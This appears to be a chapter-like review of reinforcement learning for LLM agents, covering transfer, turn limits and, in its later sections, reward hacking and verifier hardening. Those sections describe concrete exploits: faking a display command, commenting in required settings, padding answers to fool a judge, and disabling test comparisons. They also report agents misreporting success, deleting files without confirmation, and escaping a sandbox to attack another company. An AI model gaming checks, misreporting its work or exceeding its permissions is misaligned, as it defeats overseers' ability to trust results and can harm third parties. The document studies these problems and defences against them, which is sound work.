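Longer episodes make GRPO's estimate noisier. Write $X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the change in the weights that would make the action at step $t$ more probable. Given everything that happened before, $X_t$ averages zero over the policy's possible actions, so the terms from different steps are uncorrelated and their squared lengths add up. If each has an expected squared length of at most $C$, an episode of $H$ steps gives

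$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2 \le C H$$

The basic policy gradient multiplies this sum by the episode's single reward, which is between 0 and 1, so its variance is also at most $CH$. This bound grows with the number of steps. If the true gradient grows more slowly, the developer needs a larger batch for longer episodes to get an equally reliable update.

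The results on the control tasks fit this account. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the episodes from 5 steps to 200, GRPO's $v$ rose from 13 to 533 on the pendulum task and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. On the pendulum task, the smallest batch at which GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied heavily on the critic grew from 4 at 5 steps to 256 at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200 steps. On HalfCheetah at 200 steps, versions of PPO that relied moderately or lightly on the critic still led at the largest batch.

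The evidence from language models is weaker. GRPO caught up later on the terminal tasks than in mathematics, but the two settings also differed in the model, the reward and the training data, so episode length may not be the only reason. Generating the long episodes took about 80% of GRPO's computing time on the terminal tasks, so large batches take a lot of computing time in the setting where GRPO needs them most.

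Finer credit for single commands may explain less of the critic's advantage than one might expect. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ did almost exactly as well as PPO that relied lightly on the critic. The $\lambda = 1$ version never uses the change from one of the critic's predictions to the next, so much of the critic's benefit in those tasks probably came from a better baseline.

With either method, the hidden tests define success. Wei and colleagues dropped one task from their evaluation because some of its input data was missing and an empty report got full marks. If the task had been used in training, a critic would have learned to predict a high reward for empty reports, and GRPO would have ranked them above real attempts that failed.

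## What the training improves and how far it transfers

An agent's score can rise in its training environment because it plans better or because it has got used to the way one prompt is written, and both changes earn the same reward. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) compares two policies for choosing among tools. One reads each tool's description, and the other picks whichever tool has a familiar name. The two behave differently only when the names change. Until then, they make the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the one that reads descriptions.

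### Prompt overfitting

GLAM's agent handled invented object names but not synonyms for its commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) tested a milder change: they kept the commands the same and varied only how the prompt presented the situation.

Every prompt contained the goal, the possible commands, what the agent saw and what it was carrying. The first format put each item on its own line. The second changed the order of the items, the third enclosed each item in tags, and the fourth was a paragraph of prose. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps in BabyAI-Text and in TextWorld Commonsense (TWC), a text game about putting misplaced household objects where they belong.

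In TWC, Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on the first format, compared with at most 45% before. When the researchers switched to another format, success fell by over 30% in the worst cases, with the prose paragraph in TWC and the tags in BabyAI-Text. They call this prompt overfitting. Larger models also did worse in TWC when the format changed:

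| Model trained on the first format | First format | New order | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

The agents kept some of what they had learned. Averaged over all four formats, the 780-million-parameter model still succeeded 83% of the time in TWC, up from 38% before training.

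To look for a cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of different prompts, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. In the trained 780-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.997 for two different situations in the same format, but 0.46 for the same situation in two formats. The figures were almost identical before training, so reinforcement learning neither created nor removed this dependence on format.

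One remedy is to train on all four formats. The researchers also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of one situation in different formats and pushes apart those of different situations:

$$\max\big(d_{\text{same}} - d_{\text{diff}} + 1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the squared distance between two formats of the same situation, and $d_{\text{diff}}$ is the squared distance between two different situations. The loss is zero when $d_{\text{diff}}$ exceeds $d_{\text{same}}$ by at least 1. They added half of this loss to the PPO loss. The agent still acted only on prompts in the first format, and they used the other formats only to compare representations.

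| Average success over four formats | Before training | Trained on one format | Trained on all four | One format and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC, 78 million parameters | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| TWC, 780 million parameters | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| BabyAI-Text, 78 million parameters | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| BabyAI-Text, 780 million parameters | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

In BabyAI-Text, results varied so much between the five training runs that the last two columns are practically tied. The better evidence for the contrastive loss comes from a fifth format that neither method had trained on. On that format in TWC, the smaller Flan-T5 succeeded 92% of the time with the contrastive loss and 77% after training on all four formats. The larger one succeeded 86% and 80% of the time, respectively.

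The researchers also asked questions about household scenes, such as how many objects were in a given place. Counting accuracy was 9% before training, 13% after training on one format and 52% with the contrastive loss. So an agent can get much better at tidying a kitchen while learning little that helps it answer questions about the kitchen.

Recent agents call tools instead of choosing from a short list of commands, and providers can change those tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) turned the commands of ALFWorld, a text version of a household, into tool calls. They renamed the tools or merged 13 of them into 5, without changing what an agent could do. Agents trained with only one-line tool descriptions, and no list of the tools usable at each step, did well with the original tools, but their performance dropped drastically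 when the tools were merged. Agents trained with more information adapted better.

Training on more variants doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for new ones. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on seven variants of the tool interface raised scores by 3.0 points on those variants and by only 0.3 points on others. Tajdini and colleagues instead penalize an agent for choosing differently when equivalent tools have different names, much as the contrastive loss does for prompts. New interface changes reduced their trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and the penalty recovered 10.5%. Both the penalty and the contrastive loss need pairs of prompts known to mean the same thing. The reward doesn't provide these pairs, but a program can easily generate them.

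### Five environments

A new environment changes the task as well as its presentation. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, an online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; ALFWorld; and a version of BabyAI that lists the available commands at every step. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

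| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in WebShop added 57.9 points there and an average of 4.8 points in the other four environments. Averaged over all five environments, training added 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. The test sets contain 90 to 400 tasks, so differences of two or three points between individual scores could be due to chance.

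Training in another environment raised the BabyAI score by an average of 10.6 points but left the SearchQA score unchanged and lowered the ALFWorld score by 1.4 points. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent new to the environment nothing to learn from.

The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, at 18.5 points. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA searched for only the important details and found the right product. Both environments involve writing search queries, so the agent could reuse that skill.

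Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on BabyAI's list of available commands, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Reliance on the list may explain part of the decline, but it doesn't explain why the two models got worse in different environments.

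Results from Meta are less favorable. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time, and it often got worse in the others as training went on. After training in WebShop, its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8%, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 2.4 points in the same test. When they added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes, Llama's success rate fell only to 17.8%. An agent that has to ignore useless details during training may rely less on the exact appearance of one environment.

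### Harder tasks and further environments

Transfer to harder tasks within the same environment was much better. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on both kinds gave a score of 81.9 on the hard tasks. The hard tasks therefore mostly required knowing how the shop works, which the agent could also learn from easy tasks.

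The researchers recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order beat the reverse in nine of ten combinations of model and environment, but it was the best training plan in only five. For the 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop, a random mixture did better.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model in a second environment after the first, covering all 20 ordered pairs of environments. Its score in the first environment fell by an average of only 2.0 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. But the earlier training rarely helped in the second environment, where the model scored an average of 2.3 points lower than one trained there from the start.

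Training in all five environments in sequence gave about the same final scores as training on a random mixture of them. Either way, one model can learn several environments without forgetting much. This is useful for a developer who knows which environments the agent will work in, but it doesn't show how the agent would do in one it wasn't trained in. Training in only two environments still affected scores in the others. For example, training in BabyAI after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

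### Pass@(K,T): more attempts or more turns

Even within the training environment, a higher score can mean that the model solves new tasks or that it solves the same tasks more reliably. Giving the model several attempts at each task helps to distinguish the two. If the untrained model solves a task once in 50 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has mainly improved reliability.

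In mathematics, several studies found that an untrained model given enough attempts solves as many problems as the trained one. To test whether this also holds for agents, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced Pass@(K,T). It is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each may last at most $T$ turns. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts succeeded within $T$ turns, the estimate is

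$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all failures. With 2 successes in 16 attempts and $K = 8$, Pass@(K,T) is 0.77.

The turn limit matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may first have to search for the director's name. If each attempt allows only one search, it can't then search for the director's nationality, however many attempts it gets.

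Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 search questions. On 100 new questions that required two searches in sequence, the trained model solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, and the untrained model solved 77. Five questions were solved only by the trained model, and one only by the untrained model. If each of these six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training made new tasks solvable. On mathematics problems without a search tool, both models solved 84 out of 100.

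In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in four environments: FrozenLake (here without slippery ice), DeepCoder-MT (the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises it), BFCL (calling functions) and InterCode-SQL (querying databases). The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts rose to as many as 128.

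But the advantage depended on the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Environment | Full number of turns | Untrained, a quarter of the turns | GRPO, a quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
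| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, training brought no benefit in any of the four environments, and it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's DeepCoder-MT score from 42.8 to 31.5. Some tasks in FrozenLake and BFCL can't be completed in so few turns, but an agent could in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task in one turn because every submission is a complete program.

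### Single steps and recovery from errors

Zhu and colleagues then compared single decisions. They collected states from the episodes of both the trained and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, had each model choose 16 next actions in every state, and averaged the quality of those actions. In FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of a move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the score was the proportion of tests that the submitted program passed.

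| States compared | DeepCoder-MT: trained model better | FrozenLake: trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled states | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |

So the trained model completed more tasks although its individual steps were on average no better, and perhaps slightly worse. The FrozenLake result is more convincing than the DeepCoder-MT result, because a DeepCoder-MT agent with nine turns left may have good reason to submit a rough draft and see which tests fail, but this measure counts the draft as a poor step.

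The trained model's strength was recovering from errors. To create error states, the researchers made a random move away from the goal in FrozenLake and had a weaker model damage the code in DeepCoder-MT. From these states, the trained model completed 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. In DeepCoder-MT, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%.

The researchers acknowledge that these artificial errors may differ from the mistakes agents make themselves. But they also collected 191 real failed function calls in BFCL, about half from each model. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model, so its advantage isn't limited to artificial errors.

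These results explain why the number of turns matters. An agent needs turns to recover, so one with only two or three can't use a skill that helps on the fifth. During GRPO training in DeepCoder-MT, average reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, while average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

### Likely steps, unlikely episodes

Zhu and colleagues investigated how a trained agent can solve tasks that the untrained one misses even in 128 attempts, if single steps barely improve. They compared the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text, using Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks at a computer terminal.

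The untrained model found the trained model's actions only slightly surprising. The average negative log probability of an action was 12.2 for the trained model's actions and 10.3 for its own. For whole episodes, the researchers added up the differences between the two models' log probabilities:

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

where $y_t$ is everything the model writes in turn $t$, including its reasoning, and $h_t$ is what came before. This sum reached about 228 for the trained model's successful episodes and 26 for the untrained model's.

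Small differences compound over a long episode. If the untrained model gives each of 40 responses half the probability that the trained model does, the untrained model is about a trillion times less likely to produce the whole episode, even though no single response is unusual. It may be able to produce every step and still almost never produce the whole sequence.

The figure of 228 is weaker evidence than it looks. Text sampled from a model tends to be more probable under that model than under another, so we would expect a positive sum. An exact sequence of words can also be very improbable even when the task is easy, because many other sequences would solve it. The 26 is more informative because it comes from successful text that the untrained model wrote. Training made even that text more probable, as a policy gradient should.

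### BudgetMix: training with different turn limits

In ordinary training with an outcome reward, a program that passes its tests on the tenth turn gets the same reward as one that passes on the second, so an agent has little reason to get its first submission right. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect in mathematics, where models rewarded only for correct answers called tools more often than they needed to. GLAM's reward, by contrast, fell with every step the agent used.

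Zhu and colleagues' method, BudgetMix, keeps the outcome reward and varies the turn limit. Each task gets a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, in steps of 10%. The prompt tells the agent how many turns remain, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. With a short limit, only attempts with good early decisions succeed, so training reinforces those decisions. The longer limits still give the agent practice at recovering from mistakes.

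They combined BudgetMix with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, which gives separate credit to actions taken from the same state. Averaged over the three algorithms, four environments and two model sizes, BudgetMix improved on ordinary training by 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and about 1.3 with all of them. In DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score with GRPO from 31.5 to 45.5, slightly above its score without training. With BudgetMix, the quality of single steps no longer fell during training.

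Rewarding good individual steps also worked in FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the value of every move. In BFCL, where nobody can calculate these values, neither PPO's critic nor GiGPO improved results under tight limits, and a strong language model wasn't a reliable judge of individual steps either. BudgetMix doesn't require judging individual steps, so developers can use it wherever they have an outcome reward and can limit the number of turns.

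### What stayed the same during training

Outcome reward makes an agent more likely to finish the task under the conditions it trained in. If a condition varies during training, like the object names in GLAM or the turn limits in BudgetMix, the agent must cope with the variation to succeed. But the agent can depend on a condition that never changes, such as the prompt format, without losing reward.

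This account also fits the five environments. Easy and hard tasks in WebShop share the same pages and commands, so the training carried over between them. BabyAI shares neither with WebShop. But variation in training doesn't guarantee transfer, since the gain on new tool interfaces was just 0.3 points. It isn't always necessary either, because SearchQA taught a search skill that also worked in a shopping environment.

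All the trained models in these studies were small, with 78 million to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the environments were games, simulations or benchmarks. Large companies train much bigger models in many environments at once. A larger model may handle new wording better from the start, so we can't infer much about current commercial agents from the size of these drops. But the cause of the drops applies to models of any size, because the reward gives no basis for choosing between two policies that earn the same amount in training.

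### Errors that can't be undone

An agent that recovers well is valuable as long as its mistakes can be repaired. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. An untrained agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps and repairs 40% of its mistakes. A trained agent makes a mistake on 2.5% of steps but repairs 80%. These invented numbers follow the pattern Zhu and colleagues measured, in which the trained agent's steps were slightly worse but its recovery was better.

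| Chance of finishing without lasting damage | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes can be repaired | 79% | 90% |
| Mistakes can't be repaired | 67% | 60% |

The trained agent is better in the first case and worse in the second. A developer who tests it only in a resettable simulator would see only the improvement. Zhu and colleagues warn of this risk for financial and database work, but they didn't measure it. The errors they introduced were detours and damaged code, which an agent can recover from if it has enough turns.

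*Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an irreversible action early in a task limits which corrections are possible later. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent's action has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it. In one example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, an instruction began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive it had just made and reported success. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the behavior, but an agent can't undo that kind of deletion, however good it is at recovering from mistakes.

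Training with short turn limits puts more weight on early decisions, but it treats a wasted turn and a deleted folder alike unless the reward distinguishes them. A check of the final state, like AppWorld's test for unwanted changes, can penalize damage that remains at the end, but it does not penalize an agent that deletes a record and then restores it. This is harmless in a simulated database, but in a real one it may not be possible to restore the record.

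## When the environment's check can be gamed

A check can also pass a task that the agent never did. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that learned to exploit the environment's verifier during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because policies learn to exploit them too, and many developers prefer environment reward for the same reason.

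Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions written by a person. A program compares details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent. On 450 attempts that people had labeled, 99% of those the verifier passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by a language model judging alone.

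The weakness was in search tasks, where only the final answer to the user counts, so the result depends almost entirely on how the judge assesses one piece of text. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated text that looked like code, and the judge wrongly passed them. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding the same style check to every task.

The agent exploited an early version of the verifier, so the 99% may not describe that version. But even an accurate figure applies only to attempts like those in the sample, and training changes the attempts. Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and the verifier judges them perfectly but always passes a certain exploit. If a share $q$ of attempts use the exploit, the proportion of passes that are genuine is

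$$\frac{0.3\,(1-q)}{0.3\,(1-q) + q}$$

With $q = 0.003$, 99% of passes are genuine. The exploit earns a reward of 1 every time, while an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, so training makes the exploit more common. Once half of all attempts use it, only 23% of passes are genuine, even though the verifier has not changed.

### Programs that check too little

Verifiers that consist entirely of code have problems similar to those of Gaia2's verifier, which contains a language model. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three frontier models to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without doing them. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code, but they found exploits for 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, they found exploits for 47 of 89 tasks.

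A language model decided which passes were cheats, and the researchers found no false alarms in the first 49 environments they checked by hand. Because the models were told to cheat, these figures measure how many checks are weak, not how often agents exploit them. The true number of weak checks may be higher, since a task can have a flaw that three models failed to exploit.

Some of the checks covered too few cases. One task asked for a script that monitors disk health, and an agent wrote one that ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on names such as "healthy_ssd". In another task, the verifier searched a configuration file for a required setting, so an agent added the setting as a comment, which has no effect. More tests would catch both tricks, but any set of tests is finite, and an agent only has to pass those tests.

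In other tasks, the agent changed what the verifier read. One verifier ran a standard command to check whether a virtual display supported three screen sizes. An agent replaced the command with a script that printed the three sizes. Testing more sizes wouldn't prevent this, because the agent controls the program that reports them. Agents also passed this task by installing empty software packages and by starting a dummy process, so a developer who blocks one exploit may leave the others open.

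### Thin data and missing checks

A reward model is least reliable for outputs unlike any that people compared, whereas a verifier fails where its author left out a check. Even if every check it does make is correct, an exploit that uses the omission can earn the full reward every time.

This difference affects which remedies work. Training a reward model on new comparisons improves it gradually and also changes its scores for other outputs. But a single added test can completely block an exploit of a verifier, and the developer can confirm this by rerunning the exploit.

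The KL penalty is less useful against exploits of a verifier. It protects a reward model by keeping the policy close to familiar text, but an exploit may require only a small departure from the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit in a share $q$ of its attempts. A policy that copies only those attempts makes each of them $1/q$ times as probable, so its KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$, or 5.8 when $q = 0.003$. At a penalty weight of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.23, which leaves a reward of 0.77 for the exploit, compared with 0.3 for honest work.

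### Separating the workspaces and repairing the checks

Zeng and colleagues developed an automatic way to make verifiers harder to exploit. In the original tasks, the verifier shares a workspace with the agent. The researchers moved the verifier to a fresh sandbox and copied over only a specified set of files, which their system chooses by running a known solution and recording what it changes. A fake display command then stays in the agent's workspace, unless it is in a location the system copies.

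The system next runs a loop with two roles. A hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy. The system accepts a repair only if it meets three conditions:

- A reviewer finds that the repair hasn't removed important checks or changed the task.
- Stored legitimate solutions still pass.
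- A model that hasn't seen a solution or the verifier's code can still solve the task.

The hacker then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds on Terminal Bench.

One task, involving a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single repair may not be enough. After the separation, the system still copied the whole project folder, so the agent could replace the tests. The fixer restricted the copying to one file and added its own tests. The hacker then disabled the function that compared results. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker found a way to overwrite it.

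Relatively weak models did the repairs, GPT-5.6-Luna for Terminal Bench and GPT-5.6-Terra for KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics processors. Stronger models then tried to cheat on the repaired benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Tasks | Attacker | Code hidden: original | Separated | Repaired | Code visible: original | Separated | Repaired |
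|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |
| Terminal Bench (102) | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Terminal Bench (102) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 40.2 |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 96.9 | 62.9 |
| KernelBench (53) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
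| KernelBench (53) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 44.0 |

When the attackers couldn't see the verifier's code, separation alone stopped almost all cheating on KernelBench. On Terminal Bench, separation and repairs both helped. But attackers who could read the code still succeeded in 40% to 81% of attempts after the repairs. Later repairs also helped less. For Claude Opus 5 with visible code on Terminal Bench, the first two rounds of repair lowered the success rate from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the next thirteen lowered it only to 63.1%.

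The conditions for accepting a repair kept the share of legitimate attempts that passed within about two percentage points of its original level. Without those conditions, Opus 5's attacks with visible code succeeded less often, at 57.5%, but its success rate on legitimate attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, which makes the check less useful for training.

These results may overstate the protection during training. Even with the code hidden, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 17.6% of the repaired Terminal Bench tasks. A training run gives an agent many more attempts and reinforces any cheat that works. Zeng and colleagues didn't train an agent on the repaired tasks. They also used GPT-5.6-Sol to decide which passes, including its own, were cheats.

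### Planted opportunities to cheat

These experiments measure how often a model can cheat when told to. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models cheat without such instructions, using 21 text games with planted opportunities to cheat. Each game had a simulated file system that the agent could explore. A program recorded whether the agent used a planted opportunity, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behavior afterwards.

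The researchers tested twelve models in sequences of three games. The rates below are the percentage of sequences with at least one hack.

| Planted opportunity | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A file that can insert text into the opponent's input | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

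Averaged over the four types, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a mean of 17.2%. A model's rate for one kind of hack was a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less than any other model, but it tampered with its opponent's input in 31.4% of sequences, while no other model did so in more than 5.7%. A developer who tests for only one kind of cheating could therefore get a misleading result. The method also misses any exploit that the researchers didn't plant.

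In further experiments with five models, most cheated more as the games got harder. Forbidding hacks reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under that pressure.

Three of the models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the model remembered where the solution file was.

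Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most also copied cheats labeled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none), so memory of a particular file can't fully explain the effect.

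### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one task, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

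The rates in the table come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money). Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
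| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each model attempted each scenario five times, so 0.8% is one run out of 125. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes its exact rank uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

The results don't show which training caused the differences. The models differ in size, pretraining, training environments and any training against cheating, and Gray Swan tested only the finished models. Google's models appear both near the middle of the table and at the bottom, so a model's developer doesn't predict its rate well either. A low rate could mean that a company repaired its verifiers, penalized cheating directly or did something else.

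Rates in ordinary use may also differ from rates in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests. The study counted only severe cases, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

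A cheating agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with its task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they searched for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

East Money also reports an August finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat in training later developed more serious forms of misalignment. If so, a weak verifier affects a model's behavior beyond the task it checks.

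### Silver and Sutton: rewards from consequences

Despite these problems, some researchers want environments to supply much more of the reward. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, argue for this in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data.

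In their essay, Silver and Sutton argue that RLHF is limited because a rater usually judges a reply before anybody has acted on it, which they call human prejudgement. Raters can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize, so their understanding limits what the agent can learn. If the reward depends on measured consequences, the agent can discover methods that no expert would have approved in advance. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson", that systems which learn using large amounts of computing power eventually beat those built on human insight.

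People can still supply some of the measurements. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good. Silver and Sutton count this as grounded feedback because it describes a result, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe has to predict the result.

A single measurement would often make a poor goal, so they propose that a neural network combine several according to what the user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and the number of steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Let $r_\phi$ be the network's reward, $\pi_\phi$ the policy trained on it, and $F$ the user's satisfaction. The two levels are then

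$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r_\phi(\tau)], \qquad \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi}[F(\tau)]$$

The agent learns from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback determines how much each one counts. The reward comes from a network that learns from people, so this isn't environment reward in the strict sense. It also differs from ordinary RLHF because people respond to what happened to them rather than to a proposed answer.

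Silver and Sutton also argue that an adjustable reward is safer than a fixed one. If an agent told to make paperclips starts using too many resources, people will show concern, and the reward can change before the damage becomes enormous. Managers likewise revise a target when employees find ways to game it. They acknowledge that an adjustable reward doesn't guarantee alignment, and add that learning from the physical world takes time, which could slow how quickly AI improves. Agents that learn in software are slowed much less, because their environment can respond in seconds.

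### Byrnes: the alignment problem remains

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that reinforcement learning may play a much larger role in future AI. But in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that they have no workable plan for making reinforcement learning agents care about people or follow their instructions.

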